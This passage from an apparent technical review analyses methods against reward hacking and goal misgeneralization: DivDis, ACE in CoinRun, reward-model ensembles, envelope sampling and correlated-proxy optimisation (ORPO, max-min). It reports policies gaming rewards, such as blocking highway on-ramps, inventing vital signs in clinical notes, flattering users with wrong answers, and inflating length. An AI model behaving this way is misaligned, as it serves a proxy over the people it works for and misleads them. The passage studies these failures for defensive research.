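| Discounting by networks' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

The fourth row is the most informative for ensembles. The simulated annotators were designed to be much noisier at traps than elsewhere, so the agent could locate the traps from their disagreement. The networks were given no such information, but discounting by their disagreement still removed about three quarters of the visits to traps.

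However, an agent can easily avoid traps by doing very little, and this one may not have been reaching the goal. In the 10 × 10 grid, 274 visits in 100 episodes is about 2.7 per episode, worth about 11 points. Step penalties subtract at most 8 points over an 80-step episode. The agent's average reward was only 1.23, too low to include the 10 points for reaching the goal. In the 6 × 6 grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly the total penalty for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The paper describes the agent as converging on the goal, which is consistent with the observed return of 9.1 in the smaller grid but not with the true return.

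The results for simulated robots are also hard to interpret. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the standard methods PPO and SAC reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the intended level, based on a separate policy trained with a penalty on jerky joint movements, and the higher scores as exploitation. But the expert in Baimukashev and colleagues' experiments scored 4,242 on Walker2d, so agents scoring 110 or 350 probably walk very little.

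The formula also mishandles hazards, because dividing by a larger number lowers a positive value but raises a negative one toward zero. An action with an expected value of −10 and a total uncertainty of 4 scores −2, which is better than a certain −3. The agent would choose the action with the larger expected loss because it was unsure about that loss. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes a positive expected value. Subtracting a penalty, as the variance rule does, avoids the problem.

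### Training networks to disagree

An engineer can train ensemble members to extrapolate differently if they tend to extrapolate alike. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) observe in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that many functions can fit the same training data. Networks are biased toward simple ones, and every member of an ordinary ensemble shares this bias. Their method, DivDis, looks for several functions that agree on the training data but differ on new data. IRD starts from the same ambiguity, since different possible true rewards can agree in training.

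DivDis uses one network with several output layers, or heads. The training loss has two main terms. The first trains every head to predict the training labels correctly. The second reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled examples from the new setting, which is zero when their predictions are statistically independent. An optional third term stops a head from giving all the new examples the same label. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the most accurate head.

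These experiments use class labels as evidence, not rewards. The clearest test uses photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land, so a network could classify every training photograph correctly by looking only at the background. The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in the test set. Every method had two heads or two networks.

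| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows that the labels alone do not explain the improvement. Choosing between two networks hardly helps if both have learned to use the background.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With group labels for tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. Without those labels, the competing method fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis seems more dependable when nobody knows in advance which groups matter, though 55% accuracy would be a poor basis for a safety decision.

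The second training term might also help with the collapsed features of the two-sensor example. If the unlabelled frames include lava, the second sensor varies, and the heads can differ by using it. The term can then push the shared layers to preserve that sensor's signal.

### Two hypotheses about a coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to rewards in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a point for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. In the test levels the coin can be anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced this test and distinguishes the agent's failure from a badly written reward, since the written reward is correct and the agent still learns to pursue something else.

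The method, called ACE, takes as evidence the rewards that the game gave during training, which makes it the closest of these methods to using a designed reward. It also collects unlabelled images from 50 test levels. From these it produced two candidate reward functions, one for each interpretation. Each agent then played 50,000 test levels:

| Agent | Coin reached |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
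| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.70% |

The person saw one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, which is a single bit of information. Even without that information, the agent improved on standard training.

These results are encouraging, but the paper gives limited support for them. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it found the two candidates or how often it would find the right ones elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs. Their agent also trained for 100,000 steps in the test levels after the person's choice, and the standard agent did not, so some of the gain may come from practice.

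Averaging suited this game because an agent can satisfy both candidates by picking up the coin and then going to the right. If the candidates gave lava opposite values, averaging would leave the agent indifferent to it, as in the two-route example.

A designer who suspects the problem has a simpler remedy, which is to vary the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere in the test levels. But the designer has to realise that the coin's position matters before they can vary it.

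### Which differences to force

Many functions fit any training set, and most of their differences are irrelevant. Lee and colleagues give the extreme example of two classifiers that give opposite outputs on all the new data. Both depend on the same features, so the second adds no new interpretation. DivDis therefore aims for independent predictions instead of opposite ones.

Rejecting opposite pairs of heads, as Lee and colleagues do, makes sense for finding the correct classifier, but such a pair is more useful to a pessimistic agent. Suppose the greenness and heat readings are again (1, 0) for grass and (0.5, 1) for lava, and both heads give greenness a weight of −0.3. One head gives heat a weight of 0 and the other gives it +1. Both fit the training map, which contains nothing hot. They score lava at −0.15 and 0.85. Although these scores differ by 1, the minimum is −0.15, which is still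 better than grass at −0.3, so the agent drives into the lava. If the weights on heat were +1 and −1 instead, the minimum would be −1.15 and the agent would stay out.

The choice of unlabelled data also determines what the heads can disagree about. Lee and colleagues describe their new data as specifying the directions of variation that matter most. *Agree to Disagree*, a related method, also needs such examples, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without a separate set. If the frames contain no lava, the objective does not push the heads to disagree about lava. If they contain both lava and dusk, two heads could satisfy the objective by disagreeing about dusk and agreeing about lava. Adding heads would make it more likely that one of them covers the hazard, but would also flag more harmless changes.

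The size of a forced disagreement can't be read as a probability, because it depends on how strongly the engineer weights the second training term. Using its variance in r̄ − s²/(2b) would therefore give an arbitrary penalty. The heads are more useful as a list of possible rewards, which can be used to consider the worst case or to choose questions for the designer.

For IRD, an engineer could train the heads on the likelihood of the designer's choice among stored agents, and add a term that favors disagreement on frames from the new environment. DivDis requires every head to reproduce the training labels, but a head trained on the IRD likelihood could assign quite different numbers to grass and dirt as long as it explained the designer's choice. The program could then ask the designer about the frames on which the heads differ most. Her answers would be additional evidence, so an experiment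 would need a version without them to measure how much the designed reward had contributed.

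## Reward ensembles in language model training

The largest experiments on uncertainty about inferred rewards come from language model training, where reward models learn from comparisons between responses made by people or other AI models. These experiments therefore test the uncertainty estimates, but not how well a method can infer the intended reward from a designed one.

Engineers train a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. They then optimise a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

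Optimisation usually takes one of two forms. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score is selected. In reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, training changes the policy, and engineers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy (the KL penalty). In both forms, the reward model's score can keep rising after response quality has begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

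### Two studies from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts with it. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. The five members started from the same pre-trained network, trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed.

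Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, scoring up to 12,500 responses per prompt, raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with noisy labels. These percentages depend on where the score's zero lies, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Scoring each response by the lowest score any member gave it, or subtracting a variance penalty, prevented over-optimisation entirely, but using the mean score did not when the labels were noisy.

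Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. Without the variance penalty, the policy therefore moved towards responses on which the members disagreed.

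Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pre-trained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each network five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing summaries faithful to their source. They trained the reward models on human comparisons for the first two tasks and on labels for individual examples for the third. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with a separate language model that had not been trained on the same data.

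Ensembles of five reward models worked better when the members differed in their pre-training seed than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with the 3-billion-parameter models, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with different pre-training seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Under PPO, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that varied the pre-training seed.

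Some forms of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble because all the members rewarded them. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after PPO roughly 50% of the model's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Training for faithfulness produced short summaries with few numbers, since a summary with little content contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among members is informative near the boundary between better and worse responses, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

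One likely reason for the difference in verdict is that Coste and colleagues randomly flipped some labels. These flips follow no pattern, so different networks probably fit them differently, whereas every network can learn and exaggerate a human preference for slightly longer summaries. The two studies also measured PPO differently. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and distance from the starting policy within a run of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, which gives the policy more opportunity to find errors in the learned reward. The diversity of the ensembles does not explain the difference in verdict, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed.

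Full ensembles take a lot of memory, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model serving as the true reward, this closed much of the gap between a single reward model and a full ensemble of three. The paper stops at three members, citing Coste and colleagues as having seen no gain from more, but they had reported a noticeable gain from a fourth.

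### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

Similar accuracy on ordinary test data is weak evidence that reward models will agree under optimisation. The 25 largest models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pre-training seeds disagreed on the best of the same 16 responses more than half the time.

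Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the ensemble with one network, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each response, it outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the usual comparison formula averaged over reward differences drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Ordinary comparisons are enough to train both outputs. During training, σ shrinks for pairs the network ranks correctly and grows for pairs it gets wrong.

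Sun and colleagues do not use σ directly as the uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two normal distributions the overlap is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) ).

In one test, flipping a growing share of the training labels raised the measured uncertainty until half the labels were wrong, and then lowered it, as it should, because a data set with every label flipped is perfectly consistent. In another test, uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. The standard deviation of a five-member ensemble showed neither pattern clearly.

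These are averages over whole data sets, and the formula gives odd results for single responses. Suppose every σ is 1. Two responses with the same mean overlap completely, with a value of 1, but a response whose mean is 4 points higher than another's overlaps with it by only 0.14. A response with an extreme score therefore counts as nearly certain, even though an optimiser selects for extreme scores. A larger σ doesn't reliably correct this. At equal means, a response with σ = 4 has an overlap of 0.69 with a response whose σ is 1, so it counts as more certain than if its own σ were 1. The measure may depend more on how well the network separates the responses in a data set than on whether any one score is right.

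*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that identically trained reward models disagree, but its ten models are ten output layers, with 2,048 weights each, on a single frozen network of 2 billion parameters. The median variance of their scores was above 3.8 on all four test sets. Some of this variance may reflect the layers' starting weights, because they trained together for only half a pass through the data. The layers also share every feature, so they have the same limitation as a last-layer posterior.

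Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly what disagreement misses. Suppose J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ),

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ², so for a fixed σ², more disagreement means a more accurate average, because independent errors cancel. A penalty on disagreement makes sense only if σ² varies across responses and disagreement rises with it.

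Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone are not enough to detect an error shared by every evaluator. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality, such as a correct answer or a person's judgement.

In their tests with real reward models, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation may be slightly lower, because they measured the errors against another learned evaluator and show that any noise in that evaluator looks like an error shared by all four.

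### What happens once a policy optimises against them

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and subtracted ten times the overlap measure from the reward. A language model compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's and picked a winner each time. The untrained policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Training steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
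| Single | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Probabilistic | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the peak, and two of the three aggregation rules peaked below the single model. The probabilistic model peaked higher than the ensembles and declined later. It isn't clear that caution explains this gain, because the overlap penalty also favours high scores. In the example with every σ at 1, raising a response's mean by 4 points also removes about 8.6 points of penalty. Subtracting σ instead, the more obvious way to be cautious, led to worse results.

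*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses the variance of the reward to restrain the policy instead of lowering the reward. Its method, variance-aware policy optimisation, multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of that response's reward, so the policy stays closest to its starting point where the reward is least certain. The paper compares 80 ordinary PPO runs with 80 variance-aware runs in each setting.

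In the only setting with an ensemble, GPT-2 was the policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods (0.31 and 0.34), but its variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012. As a result, the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%, which benefits anyone who can do only one training run.

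Part of the reduction in risk may come from a stronger penalty overall. The algorithm as printed gives ordinary PPO a penalty weight of 1, while the ensemble's variance was typically about 4. The other six settings used policies with 500 million or 7 billion parameters, and larger language models supplied a range of scores for each response. The risk fell in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. But the experimenters defined the true reward as the midpoint of the same range, so the estimates had no shared error for the policy to exploit.

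The paper's closed-form solution is also wrong when variances differ. It makes a response's probability depend on reward divided by variance. Adding a constant to every reward would change those ratios, but it cannot change which policy is best under the paper's objective.

Afrin and Shihab give a bound on how much search can exploit an ensemble. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the response with the highest mean score out of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

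√( 2v · log K ),

where v is the variance of the mean's error, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. With σ = 1 and 12,500 candidates, the limit is 4.3 for one evaluator and 2.2 for four independent ones. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.56 have a limit of 3.5. Adding infinitely many more with the same correlation would lower it only to 3.2.

They also tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one for only 10%. This was 2.8 percentage points better than a single reward model did on average, and it reduced overrating. The minimum, the variance penalty and a rule that weighted reward models by their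 correlations each gave correct answers for 10.8% of the problems, statistically indistinguishable from the mean. With so few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) obtained a benefit without measuring disagreement. They copied some of a reward model's layers into eight parallel "experts", trained them on human comparisons, and merged them into one network by averaging their weights. Their models had 1.1 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. Under PPO, merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher true scores than four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, though the true score still declined after its peak. The baseline was also weak, since the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response only 44.6%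 of the time on one helpfulness test, less often than guessing would.

The case for averaging away individual errors is therefore stronger than that for penalising disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that the mean usually did as well as more cautious rules, although those rules did slightly better with smaller reward models. The clearest support for a penalty comes from Coste and colleagues, whose noisy labels led individual ensemble members to make more errors and so to disagree more.

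### When caution makes things worse

Too much pessimism can stop a policy from learning. When Sun and colleagues raised the weight on their uncertainty penalty from 10 to 50, the policy failed to find a stable strategy. With a weight of zero, the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model. The useful range may be narrow, and engineers can find it only with an independent measure of quality.

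Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a cautious first stage of training may increase reward hacking in the next. They trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A parameter β, unrelated to designer rationality, set how closely the policy had to stay to its reference policy. They then trained each version further against the mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on mathematics problems.

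The measure of damage adds up the amounts by which the reward models' score grew more than accuracy. Damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38, so the most conservative policy had the most damage.

However, the measure is unreliable because it divides each quantity by its value at the start of the second stage. In the least conservative run, the gap between the two ratios reached about −3 million. This would happen if accuracy rose from zero to about 36%, because the formula would then divide accuracy by a constant of about 0.00000012. The measure counts only positive gaps, so it would have recorded no damage in that run whenever the model solved any problems, and the run's low total could be an artefact.

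The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which leads the policy into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the measured variety (entropy) was almost the same in all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in their appendix implies that entropy rises with β. The value of β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't show that the first stage caused the damage. With only three runs, an increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

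The result is a reason to test staged training more carefully, but it is weak evidence that conservatism causes reward hacking. It also concerns only one kind of conservatism, staying close to a reference policy. The second stage maximised the mean of the reward models, so it did not test pessimism about uncertain rewards.

### Choosing what to label before optimising

If evaluators share an error, someone has to supply outside evidence about it, and the choice of responses to check matters. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling, which uses a single AI judge instead of an ensemble:

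1. Optimise the policy against the current judge, to find out which responses the judge would encourage.
2. Sample from this optimised policy, giving extra weight to its rarer responses.
3. Obtain true labels for the sample.
4. Correct the judge, and optimise the original policy against the corrected version.

Labels usually cover typical responses from the original policy. A judge may be accurate on nearly all of these and still overrate a rare kind of response, which optimisation then makes common.

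In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, with 8 billion parameters, followed a rubric that rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs. Some notes invented vital signs that nobody had mentioned. Only 1.6% of the original policy's notes contained three or more, so eight typical notes would have only a 12% chance of including even one of these. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had a language model revise the rubric, and trained the policy for 128 updates:

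| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sample | 1.0% | 0.658 |
| Untrained policy, for comparison | 1.6% | 0.651 |

The method prevented the hacking, but the final policy was barely better than the untrained one. A stronger language model supplied the labels and the quality scores in place of physicians.

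A second experiment tested flattery by having a 27-billion-parameter model choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and 37.7% after optimisation against a judge that rewarded agreement. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on typical answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from the envelope. The researchers computed the optimised policy exactly instead of training it, so the experiment isolates the choice of labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

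The clinical rubric is the closest thing in these experiments to a designed reward, because someone wrote it. It omitted a penalty for invention, much as Alice's flight-shopping reward omitted a penalty for overnight flights. Unlike IRD, envelope sampling does not use the rubric to infer what its author wanted. It assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's and relies on new labels to correct the difference. Normally, nobody can verify that assumption.

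A designer could apply the same procedure to a reward function by training an agent on the proxy and labelling a sample of its behaviour, including rare behaviour. The sample would still have to come from environments that contain the hazard.

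## Planning for every true reward that correlates with the designed one

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) has taken designed rewards further in deep reinforcement learning than any other work, and it does so without a posterior. It assumes only that the designed reward, or proxy, is correlated with the true reward in the situations a known reference policy encounters. Many possible true rewards meet this condition, so the agent looks for behaviour that scores well on the proxy without risking much under any of them. The evidence is the designed reward, the reference policy and a number, r, for the strength of the correlation.

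One of their examples is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars merge with human traffic. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, which correlates with shorter journeys among human drivers. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that the highway flows freely while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The correlation fails here, although it holds in ordinary driving because people almost never stop on a ramp for good.

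### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A policy's occupancy measure, μ, gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{the agent is in s and takes a at step t} ].

The policy's normalised return is the average reward over this distribution. To compare two rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. The correlation r is the average product of the rescaled rewards under the same policy. They require r to be positive, and say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

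The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy's occupancy has moved from the reference policy's:

χ² = Σ ( μ_new − μ_ref )² / μ_ref.

It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically and grows quickly if the new policy spends much time where the reference policy spends little.

Suppose a vehicle's reference policy spends a quarter of its time on each of four streets, and the designed reward gives +1 to streets A and B and −1 to streets C and D. Any policy that stays on A and B has an average designed reward of 1. If the policy divides its time equally between them, χ² is 1. If it spends 85% of its time on A and the rest on B, χ² is about 2.

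### The worst reward that still fits

Call the rescaled proxy P. Any rescaled true reward with correlation r can be written as

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · U,

where U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with P. The proxy gives no information about U. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, U's average under the new policy can't be lower than −√(χ² − E[P]²), where E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward. The subtraction removes the part of the move that lies along the proxy, which U cannot exploit. The new policy's true return, minus the reference policy's, is therefore at least

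r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − E[P]² ),

in standard deviations of the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive this bound by a longer route, and show that some reward in the set attains it. For the four streets with r = 0.6, it gives:

| Time on A | Time on B | χ² | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
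| 68% | 32% | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 85% | 15% | 2 | −0.2 |

All three policies earn the same proxy reward. The third might still be worse than the reference policy, because a true reward of −0.53 on A, 1.73 on B and −0.6 on C and D also has a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. The proxy gives A and B the same reward, so relying heavily on either is risky.

Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a looser bound, (1/r) · ( E[P] − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ), which gives 0.18 and −0.22 for the last two rows. The two bounds always change sign at the same point, which is χ² = 1.56 in this example. So the newer bound measures the guaranteed gain more accurately, but both bounds guarantee an improvement for the same policies.

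If the new policy enters a state that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward in that state, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. An agent that followed the bound exactly would avoid the lava in Lavaland even without a feature for lava, provided the reference policy avoided it too.

### From the bound to an algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the average proxy reward minus λ√χ². The theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Each round of training goes as follows:

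1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell these records from the reference policy's.
3. Use its output to estimate how much more often the current policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does.
4. Subtract a penalty that grows with this ratio from the proxy reward, and update the policy with PPO.

Liu and colleagues' max-min policy optimisation follows the same steps but maximises the tighter bound. Neither method needs the normalising constant of IRD or a separate agent for each candidate reward. The set contains every reward function with the right correlation, including nonlinear ones and those that a neural network could represent.

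Language model training usually penalises changes in the policy's action probabilities rather than in its occupancy. The two penalties are equivalent when the model writes a single response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of action-based penalties can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

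They also prefer chi-squared (χ²) divergence to the usual KL divergence because it penalizes unusual states much more heavily. If a policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds about 7 to the KL divergence and 999 to χ².

### Five test environments

| Environment | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed, with smaller terms for smooth driving | Journey time, with the same smaller terms |
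| Pandemic | Infections and the severity and stability of lockdowns | The same, plus political cost |
| Glucose | Cost of treatment | Risk to the patient's health |
| Tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes |
| Language model | A small reward model | A larger reward model |

The first four proxies are designed rewards, though earlier researchers chose them to illustrate reward hacking. The fifth comes from comparisons, so it is not evidence about inference from a designed reward. The reference policy for traffic imitates a model of human driving, the one for the pandemic imitates a mixture of realistic and invented lockdown policies, and the one for glucose imitates a standard insulin controller.

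Laidlaw and colleagues trained each agent five times on the proxy and measured its true return. The table shows median returns, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
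| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Every agent did much worse than the reference policy without a penalty and better than it with ORPO. In the traffic and glucose tasks, ORPO closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only 11%. The best variant there, which used a KL penalty on states, closed 21%. For the language model, the difference between the last two penalties is within the variation between runs.

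For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true return. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do this. Outside the language-model test, they tried χ² penalties as weak as 0.01 times the proxy's standard deviation, which the theory would justify only for a correlation of 0.99995. The experiments therefore show that a good penalty strength exists, but not that the theory can find it.

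### Optimising against the worst reward

Liu and colleagues reran the five environments with their own method. They tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return, a choice that doesn't require the true reward. ORPO's penalty was still tuned on true return, which gave it an advantage. Their reference scores differ from the earlier ones, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

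| Environment | r | True return: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true return in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

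Max-min optimisation beat the reference policy on true return in all five environments. ORPO had a higher true return than max-min in three of them but fell below the reference policy in the pandemic environment. For the language model, an ensemble of five reward models reached 16.12, lower than both methods, but Liu and colleagues averaged the models' scores and did not try a pessimistic rule.

Max-min optimisation gives better worst-case returns everywhere. These returns are in standard deviations, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set. All five max-min policies score below 0, so by the method's own criterion, copying the reference policy would have been better. The max-min policies did achieve gains in true return, but the bound doesn't guarantee those gains, or that any of the five policies avoids reward hacking.

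The sizes of the worst-case figures are also doubtful. For a fixed policy, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 shrinks the factor √(1 − r²) by only 4%. Liu and colleagues report a worst case of −268 for the traffic policy at r = 0.3, so the figure at r = 0.1 should be about −280, but they report −2,795. Perhaps a few states with very large estimated ratios dominate the averages, which would make the result depend heavily on the sample.

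### When the discriminator is undertrained

Both methods work only as well as they estimate which states are unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code updated the discriminator too few times in each round. In the traffic environment, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, about what a network would get by assigning a probability of one half to everything (2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.39). With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2.

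The undertrained version let policies enter states that the reference policy never visits. In traffic, the ORPO policy spent about 0.038% of its time in such states. Better training halved that share, and both of Liu and colleagues' methods reduced it to zero in the sampled trajectories. The worst-case returns in the table leave these states out, so they understate the difference.

The extra updates raised training time from 5 to 10 hours in the traffic environment and from 7 to 37 hours in the glucose environment. With them, ORPO's true return improved in the pandemic environment and slightly in glucose, but fell from −666 to −799 in traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 in the tomato environment.

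In the pandemic and glucose tests, the discriminator flagged no unvisited states. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to detect them. Such a failure would be a version of the feature-collapse problem, but a discriminator has an advantage over an encoder frozen in advance because it trains on the new policy's own states. In the two-sensor example, once the agent has touched lava, the discriminator has examples in which the second sensor reads 5 and can learn that this marks a new state. The agent has to touch the lava first, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

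### Adding known features

The set of all correlated rewards includes some very strange ones. With r = 0.6, a state that the reference policy visits once in 10,000 steps could have a true reward about 80 standard deviations below the mean. A policy that spent 1% of its time there could lose 0.8 standard deviations of average reward. Liu and colleagues recognise that such a broad set can make an agent overcautious, so they restrict it to weighted sums of known features. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which must be zero or above, so the designer must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

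They trained this linear version with the proxy's features and evaluated it twice, once for the worst case over weights on the proxy's features and once for the worst case over weights on the true reward's features. The true reward has journey time instead of speed in traffic, and adds political cost in the pandemic.

| Policy | Traffic: proxy's features | Traffic: true features | Pandemic: proxy's features | Pandemic: true features |
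|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

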